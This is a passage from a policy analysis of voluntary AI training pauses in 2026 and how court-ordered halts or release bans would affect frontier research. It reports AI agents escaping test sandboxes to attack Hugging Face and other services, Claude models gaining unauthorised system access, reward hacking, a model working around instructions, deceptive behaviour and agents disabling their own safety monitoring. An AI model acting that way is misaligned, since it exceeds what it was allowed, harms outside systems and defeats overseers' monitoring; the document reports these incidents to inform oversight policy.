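OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work several times in 2026 without a court order. Most of these pauses lasted one to six weeks, and none stopped all of a company's work. Since no judge has yet stopped a frontier developer from training, these pauses are the best evidence of how much time a developer would lose to a court-ordered halt.

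### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test rather than pursuing aims of their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

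On 20 July, OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing and moved to shut them down. It then barred its frontier models from any research job in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. In late July it also began a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for deployment. The public learned of this pause only after it had ended, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August.

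OpenAI's second reason for caution was Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for such a model, so the company slowed Astra's development and delayed its release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI dealt with both problems in the same weeks and with many of the same measures.

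OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run the longest. It first trained and tested models on a smaller scale to check their behaviour and its own safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold lasted 39 days if it began on the day OpenAI discovered the attack. The larger runs that OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra, and the first version came out on 3 September.

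### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and briefly paused its internal ones.

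Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, the tools a model may use, and a way of scoring its work. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending staff review or better monitoring software.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own RL pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

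The same post disclosed two earlier interruptions. In February Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had started to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the software around them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards.

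Anthropic took months to reveal these events, and OpenAI revealed its two-week pause only afterwards. Companies may well have made other pauses in 2026 that none of them has mentioned.

### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and, according to its incident report, "subsequently decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). Inference means running an existing model. This pause was much broader than the one in the summer because it also covered OpenAI's own use of its best models with tools.

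OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that this was hours after the company disclosed its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites. But that behaviour dated from the summer, and OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to the events of 20 September.

News reports also disagree about the date of the incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September. The incident report gives 20 September, as Kahn (2026) also notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the company, as quoted by ANI. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September,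 so the earlier date is a mistake.

The company stopped one training run first and the rest later, by 25 September at the latest, so the full pause lasted between 6 and 11 days.

OpenAI spent part of that time having teams of agents attack its defences. They found previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed. It made this public on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

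### The pauses side by side

By July, OpenAI had halted internal deployment of a long-horizon model, one that can work on a task for a long time. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing deployment while it built new safeguards and for explaining what had happened. But he objected that safeguards do not fix the underlying problem if a model will work around its instructions to finish a task.

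In September OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

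The table covers interruptions to development and to first releases. It leaves out Anthropic's June suspension of its newest models because customers were already using them (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
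| Anthropic, April | Faults in RL environments, which staff could not check fast enough | Changes to RL environments | Testing and repair of those environments | About a month | New certification for each repaired environment | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, by July | A long-horizon model that got round its instructions | Internal deployment of that model | Unclear | Unclear | New safeguards | Mowshowitz |
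| OpenAI, late July | Attack on Hugging Face | RL training of the latest models intended for deployment | Some research, under new controls | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, to 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | At most about 39 days | New safety and security requirements | OpenAI |
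| OpenAI, from 7 August | Possible critical cyber capabilities in Astra | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Astra work that met the stricter security rules | 27 days until release | Safeguards required by the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, July to August | Three incidents during cyber evaluations | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Other evaluations | Several weeks for external tests, less for internal ones | Better sandboxes, monitoring and rules for partners | Anthropic |
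| Anthropic, July to August | The same incidents | Higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | New monitoring, and human review of some environments | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | An agent's access to the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | 6 to 11 days | A verified repair and further attacks on its own defences | IANS |
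| OpenAI, September | Deception by GPT-6.1 Astra in internal tests | Public launch of that model | Unclear | No new date | None announced | Engadget |
| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | ETV Bharat |

In every case the company itself decided when it had met the condition. OpenAI's two conditions for ending the September pause were fairly specific, but outsiders could not check either before training resumed.

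### Whether lawsuits caused the pauses

Florida's motion for a temporary injunction came so close to the September pause that it is easy to assume one caused the other. The order of events rules out the simplest version of that story:

- 20 September: an OpenAI agent reaches the internet, and the company stops the training run.
- 25 September: OpenAI announces the wider pause.
- 28 September: Florida asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval.
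- 1 October: OpenAI resumes training, with Florida's motion undecided.
- 14 October: eight more states sue OpenAI.
- 23 October: OpenAI reveals that it has resumed.

The motion did not prompt the announcement, which came three days earlier, and it did not stop OpenAI from resuming training three days after it was filed. When the eight states sued, OpenAI was already training again but had not said so publicly.

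Florida wrote in its motion that OpenAI and Altman had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", WLRN reports. The state was arguing that the company could not stop unless somebody forced it to. The September pause weakens that argument, because OpenAI did stop. But within 11 days OpenAI decided on its own that it was safe to continue, and Florida wants an independent party to make that decision. Now that OpenAI has resumed, it can no longer argue that an order would
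be only a small burden on the company.

Florida's June complaint is a more plausible cause because it came before all of OpenAI's pauses with known dates, but the pauses followed the incidents much more closely. OpenAI began its first RL pause within days of discovering the attack on Hugging Face, several weeks after the complaint. The September pause came within five days of another incident.

What OpenAI stopped also suggests that it was responding to the incidents more than to the June complaint. It stopped models from running code and using tools in its research systems, where the agents had caused trouble. A company worried mainly about the complaint would have changed its advertisements or its rules for teenagers.

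Anthropic paused similar work, including evaluations and RL environments, in the summer after similar incidents. No state had then asked a court to halt its development, and the nonprofits did not sue it until November. It faced several copyright suits, but they were unrelated to escaped agents. This suggests that an incident can be enough to cause a pause without a halt suit, although Anthropic may have feared that it would be the next company to face one.

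Fear of future liability is harder to rule out. After July, OpenAI could no longer tell a court that nobody expected its agents to attack outsiders on this scale. It is easier to prove a company negligent if it knew of a danger and carried on, and a jury may be more willing to award punitive damages against it. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them that suffered a loss might sue.

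A pause is cheap by comparison. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a pause left 100,000 chips idle for 14 days, at $2 per chip per hour, the company would lose about $67 million, less than a twentieth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. At that price, a careful lawyer could recommend a two-week pause even if nobody at the company worried about safety.

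OpenAI's posts about its pauses do not give litigation as a reason. This is weak evidence that litigation played no part, because a company's lawyers would be unlikely to want it to announce that it had stopped training for fear of being found negligent. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers and AI experts, as Condon notes, and its managers may have been alarmed by what their agents had done. Each of these would push the company toward pausing, and internal messages might show which mattered most.

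Liability could also make companies less open about pauses. A developer that announces a pause admits that it thought its training was unsafe, and Florida has already used OpenAI's disclosures against the company. A developer that expects the same may prefer to pause quietly or to describe the pause as maintenance.

This evidence suggests that the incidents caused the pauses and that lawsuits seeking to halt development contributed little. The general threat of liability may have made OpenAI stricter, but there is no good way yet to estimate how much.

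### From days to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of what a pause costs in progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the growth of the best score since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. At 15 points a year, the most a pause can cost is its length in days multiplied by 15 and divided by 365:

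| Interruption | Days | Maximum loss in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| September pause, shortest estimate | 6 | 0.25 |
| September pause, OpenAI's count | 11 | 0.45 |
| RL pause in the summer | 14 | 0.58 |
| Hold on the largest RL run | 39 | 1.60 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. A loss of 0.58 points is about 3% of that 17-point rise. It is also close to the uncertainty in the index, since Epoch gives OpenAI's older model o1 a score of 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one. Nobody could detect an 11-day pause in these data, even if it had delayed development by the full 11 days.

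The scores rule out a large slowdown by September. Between GPT-5 and Astra, OpenAI's best score rose about 16 points a year, slightly faster than Epoch's trend. But OpenAI may have done most of Astra's training before July, so the summer's interruptions could have a larger effect on later models.

Some progress continued during the pause, although the figures in the table assume that all of it stopped. During the summer pause, OpenAI stopped RL training of certain models but did not announce any halt to pretraining, and it kept moving research jobs onto safer systems. Its researchers could still design experiments, prepare data and test ideas on small models. The September pause was broader, but it applied only to the most capable models.

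A pause delays the next model only if other work needed for that model has to wait for the paused work. If a team needs three more weeks to prepare data for the next training run, a two-week pause in the current run may not delay the next one.

The other assumption is that the company never makes up the lost time. A paused RL run can continue from where it stopped, and the company can lend the chips to another project and borrow some back later. Staff can also use the pause to fix problems that would have slowed them down anyway. During its April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the RL environments it was using, including broken tasks. A model learns little of value from a broken task, so the repairs probably made later training more efficient.

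Suppose the paused work accounted for 60% of a company's progress and the company later made up a third of the loss. A 14-day pause would then set the company back 14 × 0.6 × 2/3, or 5.6 days, which is about 0.23 ECI points. The 60% and the one-third are both guesses, and OpenAI has not published enough to measure them.

However, the summer's events also caused delays that the lengths of the pauses do not include. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It now monitors far more of its training, and estimates that monitoring inference adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks. A training run that would have taken 60 days without monitoring would take 72 days on the same chips if it consisted entirely of monitored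 inference. That 12-day delay is slightly longer than the September pause, and it would recur with every such run.

OpenAI can avoid some of that delay by adding chips, and not all training is inference. But the example shows that a permanent safeguard can easily delay development more than the pause to install it. A court order for continuous monitoring might therefore slow AI development more than an order for a short halt.

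OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident. If it had been training that model for weeks, abandoning it may have delayed OpenAI more than the pause did. The delay would be shorter if OpenAI could restart from an earlier version, as Anthropic did in February when it gave up three days of training.

It is easier to put an upper limit on the delay to Astra's release than on the delay to research. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it was slowing the model down, and 45 days after discovering the attack on Hugging Face. It had not published a planned release date. The delay was about three weeks if OpenAI had planned to release Astra in mid-August, but there may have been almost none if it had always planned for September. Forty-five days is a sensible upper limit, unless the company had been ready to release Astra before the attack.

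### Anthropic's promise to pause

Managers decided on these pauses after something had gone wrong. A developer can also promise in advance to pause under certain conditions. The best-known promise of this kind was in earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was first published in 2023 and sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Under those versions, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

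Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would fall behind and become less able to do useful safety research. On this view, pausing alone would put the company at a large disadvantage and give the world hardly any extra time.

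Critics replied that the company had given up the promise just as it was becoming relevant. Transformer, an AI policy publication, called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR told TIME magazine he worried that danger would increase gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. A fixed condition for pausing at least provides such a moment. Making a pause depend on a lead is also a problem because the leading developers are usually close together, so each can nearly always say that it is not far enough ahead to stop. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

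Events later in the year offer some support to both sides. Anthropic paused RL environments in the summer, after the old promise had ended, so the change did not stop it from interrupting its training. But that pause lasted weeks and did not affect most of the company's work. The old promise mattered most for a pause of many months that would let rivals overtake Anthropic, and nothing in 2026 tested whether the company would accept one.

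OpenAI's experience with Astra is the better argument for written rules. The company's Preparedness Framework committed it to stronger safeguards at the critical level, and when Astra seemed to reach that level, OpenAI slowed development and delayed the release. It might have done so anyway, but the rule gave staff a reason they did not have to invent under pressure. OpenAI can also change the rule, and by 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

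Lawsuits may make such promises rarer. Florida accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan. A company that breaks a promise to pause could face both kinds of claim, and would be much easier to sue than one that had promised only to consider the risks. Anthropic gave competition, not legal risk, as its reason for changing the policy, but lawyers at any developer now have good reason to advise against a firm commitment to stop.

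## Whether internal research continues when release is delayed

OpenAI kept developing models in autumn 2026 while one of its releases was on hold. In September it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. KSL reports that OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Five days later, the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model that the public could not use. A court order that only blocked releases would leave a developer free to do the same.

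### How outsiders can measure the internal gap

Only the developer knows how good its best internal model is, so outsiders must infer how far it is ahead of the released models from dates and scattered disclosures. The simplest measure is the time between a model's first internal use and its release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about six months after first using it internally, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

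Developers sometimes mention internal use in reports such as system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". This confirms that staff had the model before customers did, but not for how long.

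Companies also publish results from models they have not released, as OpenAI has done repeatedly in mathematics. In July 2025 one of its experimental models reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. In May 2026 another unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the ten advances came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model".

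| OpenAI model | First published result | Public release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Benchmark scores, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Olympiad model | July 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| First Proof model | 20 February 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Model that disproved the Erdős conjecture | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ten mathematical results, about August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | About a month |
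| Model behind the 722 manuscripts | September 2026 | No date announced by 6 October 2026 | Not yet known |

Each lag in the table is a minimum, because the model must have existed for some time before OpenAI published a result from it. OpenAI often does not name the model, so it is hard to tell when, or whether, the public received it. The released version can also differ from the announced one. The Decoder notes that the final o3 did worse on one benchmark than the preview version outsiders had tested.

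The table also covers only OpenAI, though other developers have such models. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have announced mathematical advances too, and that one of these advances came from an unreleased research version of a model.

A lag in days can be roughly converted into a capability gap. At 15 ECI points a year, the frontier moves about 1.25 points in one month and about 4.8 in 117 days. Release does not fully close the gap, because the company is usually training a successor by then. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, for future versions of Astra, six days before releasing the first version.

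### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October publication is the most detailed public evidence of what an unreleased model can do. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model therefore solved fewer than 722 problems.

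The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI product. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes, citing Scientific American, that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That effort reportedly took a large group of agents and millions of dollars in computing. The October results suggest that the model can also do research mathematics fairly cheaply.

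Many of the proofs still need checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A Lean proof can show that an argument is valid, but not that the result is new or important. OpenAI did not publish its prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

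Even if every proof is correct, the manuscripts do not show how large the gap is between internal and released models. To measure it, someone would have to give a released model the same 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and computing time, and compare the results. Ordinary benchmarks would help little, because OpenAI turned to open problems only after its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests. If a released model and an internal one both score close to 100%, the test cannot show which is better, and the ECI could understate the gap for the same reason.

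The gap may also widen quickly. OpenAI claimed in September that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who advised OpenAI on the publication asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community cannot use. OpenAI plans to continue testing such problems on its unreleased models.

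### What each kind of ban would leave running

The table below assumes that a court restricts new frontier models at one company and lets it keep selling and using its existing ones.

| Stage | Ban on release | Ban on RL training | Ban on internal use | Ban on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale research | Continues | Continues, except for RL experiments | Continues with older models | Depends on whether small models count |
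| Pretraining | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| RL training | Continues | Stops | Continues, if training does not count as use | Stops |
| Internal deployment | Continues | Continues with finished models | Stops for new models | Continues with finished models |
| Release | Stops | Continues with finished models | Continues | Continues with finished models |

A ban on release could even help researchers at first. Answering customers' questions takes many chips, and those reserved for a new model would be free for experiments until the ban ended.

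A ban on RL training would mostly hold back skills such as programming and operating a computer. The developer could partly compensate by training a new model on solutions that an older one had written, or by giving a finished model more computing time for each question. Charnock and colleagues note that extra computing time can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what would be expected from its training. The developer could also continue pretraining and have several models ready for RL training when the ban ended.

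If a ban covered only internal use, the developer could sell a model to other AI researchers but could not let its own researchers use it. They would have to rely on older models or buy a competitor's.

The ban's effect would also depend on how the judge defined internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as access and usage exclusively within the organisation that developed the system. Under that definition, a developer could escape the ban by selling the model to a handful of customers. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can also use it. Their definition would work better for a judge who wanted to slow research.

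Either definition would be hard to apply. An internal model that runs an experiment for its successor is doing useful work, but its developer may also be testing it. Kwon and Casper add that staff may gradually come to rely on an experimental model, with no single moment of deployment.

A ban on all development would stop the most work, but staff could still think, collect data, write code, plan experiments and order chips. If a company had 50% more chips at the end of a six-month ban than at the start, it could finish a training run in 60 days instead of 90, and so recover one of the six months on its first run.

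### Which requests in the halt suits would reach research

As quoted by WLRN, Florida's proposed order covers the development of "any artificial intelligence models" without outside approval. Read literally, this includes the small models that researchers train to test an idea, so the order could interrupt research at its earliest stage. But it does not mention the use of finished models, so OpenAI's engineers could continue using Astra to write code for its successor, even if they could not train the successor.

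OpenAI's September pause covered fewer models but more activities. An order modelled on it would stop staff from using a frontier model with tools for research and from working on the next model.

The eight states target self-improving models, so research is central to their request. Arkansas also wants a halt to "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. This could cover cyber evaluations and RL training. But a developer needs tests to find out whether its safeguards are adequate, so a judge would have to exempt safety testing. OpenAI would then have an incentive to describe as much of its work as possible as safety testing.

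The nonprofits' request would affect the most research. They want the five developers to suspend training and deployment of next-generation models until the companies prove that people can control the technology, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, citing Al Jazeera. In Public Citizen's announcement, one plaintiff also complained that developers are "handing over AI research and development to AI itself".

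Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, argues that a halt requires government inspections and the power to stop forbidden work, not just limits on public release. This fits how research works, since developers can continue it internally without releasing anything. But a California court has no inspectors of its own and would have to appoint a monitor.

### A six-month ban on release

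Suppose a court bars a developer from releasing new models for six months, while research continues to improve its best internal model at 15 ECI points a year. The internal model improves by 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 points during the ban and the best released model doesn't change, so the gap between them grows by 7.5 points. If the gap was 2 points when the ban began, it is 9.5 points when the ban ends.

The company could then release the improved model immediately, giving the public six months of progress in one day. That jump would be more than two-fifths as large as the one from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The delay would have held back the release by up to six months without slowing the research.

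In practice, the ban would probably affect the research somewhat. Let *r* be the pace of research under the ban, as a multiple of what it would have been without one. Over six months the gap grows by 7.5 × *r* points, and the research falls 6 × (1 − *r*) months behind:

| Effect of the ban on research | *r* | Growth in internal gap | Delay to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 1.2 | 9 points | None; research gains 1.2 months |
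| No effect | 1 | 7.5 points | None |
| 20% slower | 0.8 | 6 points | 1.2 months |
| Half as fast | 0.5 | 3.75 points | 3 months |

People who want slower development should hope for a small gap at the end of a release ban, because a large one would mean research had carried on as usual.

The ban would make research faster only if it freed something researchers needed, such as chips. Internal models may also speed up research, but they would probably have done so without the ban. If they raised the normal pace from 15 to 18 points a year, the gap would grow by 9 points in six months, but *r* would still be 1 because the ban had not changed the pace.

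Research could slow if the developer lost revenue, computing power or data from users. Losing the data would probably matter least, because existing products would still supply conversations and developers can build RL tasks without customers. But customers use a new model in ways that staff do not think of, so the company would discover some of the model's faults later. Computing power depends mainly on money, and a developer that has already paid for its chips would not lose them in the first weeks of a ban.

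### How much AI research AI already does

If models do much of a company's research, the company gains a great deal from continuing to use its best model internally. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here covers work that Claude carries out under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and no outsider has repeated the measurement.

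OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people choose the priorities. This, too, is the company's own measurement. Over half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

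Other figures sound more dramatic but are harder to interpret. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. Kwon and Casper cite a remark by Dario Amodei that AI had generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. Anthropic later gave a figure of over 80% for code it merged into its systems in May 2026. This is lower, presumably because the two figures count different things.

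A fourfold speedup on some tasks speeds up research as a whole by much less. Suppose programming takes up 30% of a research project's time, and AI makes it four times as fast. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775 of its former time, so it runs about 1.3 times as fast. To double the overall pace, AI would have to speed up two-thirds of the work fourfold. Much of the time not spent programming is spent waiting for experiments to finish, including training runs, which faster programming does not shorten.

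The capability scores show no sign of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Epoch's best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, close to the trend since 2024, even though AI's share of the work was growing quickly in the later part of that period. If the pace had doubled, the score would be rising by about 30 points a year.

These scores mostly reflect released models, so they might not show a speed-up that began in the summer of 2026 and affected only models still inside the companies. They would be more likely to show a doubling in the pace of progress that began in March. After six months, such a doubling would have put the best internal model 7.5 points above the trend, but Astra, released in September, scored close to the trend.

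A steady pace is also compatible with AI doing valuable research. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so developers may need AI's help just to keep up their earlier pace. In that case, a ban on internal use could slow them considerably. The evidence so far is not enough to tell whether this is happening or AI's contribution is still small.

### Laws that reach internal use

For years, most safety policies focused on testing a model before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that developers had borrowed this approach from consumer products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer. But an AI model can cause harm while the developer is still testing it or using it internally. For example, a ban on release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the September incident.

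Internal versions can also be riskier than released ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because the developer has not trained them to refuse harmful ones. Internal models may also be able to read a company's private code and launch training runs, access that no customer could give a released chatbot.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, partly covers internal use. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. It must review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally". It must send the state confidential summaries of these risks every quarter and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

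Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in the law. It does not define "extensively", so a developer can argue that a model is still in development. The state receives summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to check them. A model may also change considerably between quarterly summaries, and the developer decides which changes are large enough to disclose.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical rules on internal use but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports. It also requires large developers to register with the state. Officials would then know which companies to watch, but not which models those companies were using.

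The European Union's AI Act may reach further, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably includes most internal deployment there, though no one has tested that interpretation. Many frontier developers do most of their research in the United States, so it is less clear how much of that work the Act would cover.

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life. Their reports must also describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). But developers don't have to produce a detailed report until they place the model on the market. If a model stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general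 description of the developer's safety procedures.

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before using a model for research. A ban on release could reduce what officials and the public learn, because California's public transparency report and the EU's detailed report both depend on release. If a court delayed a release by six months, both reports could be six months late, though California would still receive its quarterly summaries.

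A judge could avoid this by ordering the developer to report on its internal models while the ban lasted. Charnock and colleagues provide a useful list of what to ask for, including scores on benchmarks of AI research, the share of internal computing that goes to unreleased models, how long the models work without human direction, and how many of their changes to the training process an expert reviews. They suggest new benchmark scores at least every 90 days, and confidential reports to regulators or auditors where publication would reveal trade secrets.

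Outside inspection of internal systems is also practical. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to the same paper. But for now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how developers decide whether to deploy models internally than about how they decide whether to release them.

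### Less visible or less capable

The main argument against a release ban is that it would make AI harder for outsiders to observe without slowing the internal work that determines how fast it improves. Once a model is public, users report its faults, researchers study it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces no such signals. They also describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because a company's internal use of models today shapes the products it will sell later.

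Supporters of a release ban can reply that releases pay for research. Anthropic's reported revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026. At a constant $9 billion rate, the company would have taken in about $5 billion over those seven months. It would have taken in about $16.5 billion if the rate grew by a constant percentage, or about $21.6 billion if it grew by the same amount each month. Growth therefore added between $11 billion and $16 billion in revenue, at least seven times what Anthropic agreed to pay authors.

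A release ban would have cost less than that, because some of the growth came from new customers for existing models. But the possible loss is much larger than any payment in the copyright cases, and it would continue as long as the ban did.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that a company may eventually gain much more from using a very capable model itself than from selling it. A developer in that position might choose to release less even without a court order, and a ban on release would hardly affect its plans.

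No developer is clearly in that position yet. OpenAI and Anthropic still compete hard for customers and need enormous sums for chips. But investors can replace lost revenue if they expect the ban to end, because their money would fund a better model that the company could sell a few months later. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026 was more than seven times the largest estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue.

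How much a release ban slows research therefore depends heavily on how long the ban lasts. A six-month ban would probably slow research only a little, because the developer would already have its chips and could borrow or raise money to cover the loss. If the ban reduced the pace of research by 10%, the work would fall about 18 days behind. A ban with no end date could slow research much more, because investors would not know when they might be repaid. Plaintiffs who want to slow research within months would need an order that directly restricts training or internal use.

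## Rival developers and the antitrust problem of slowing together

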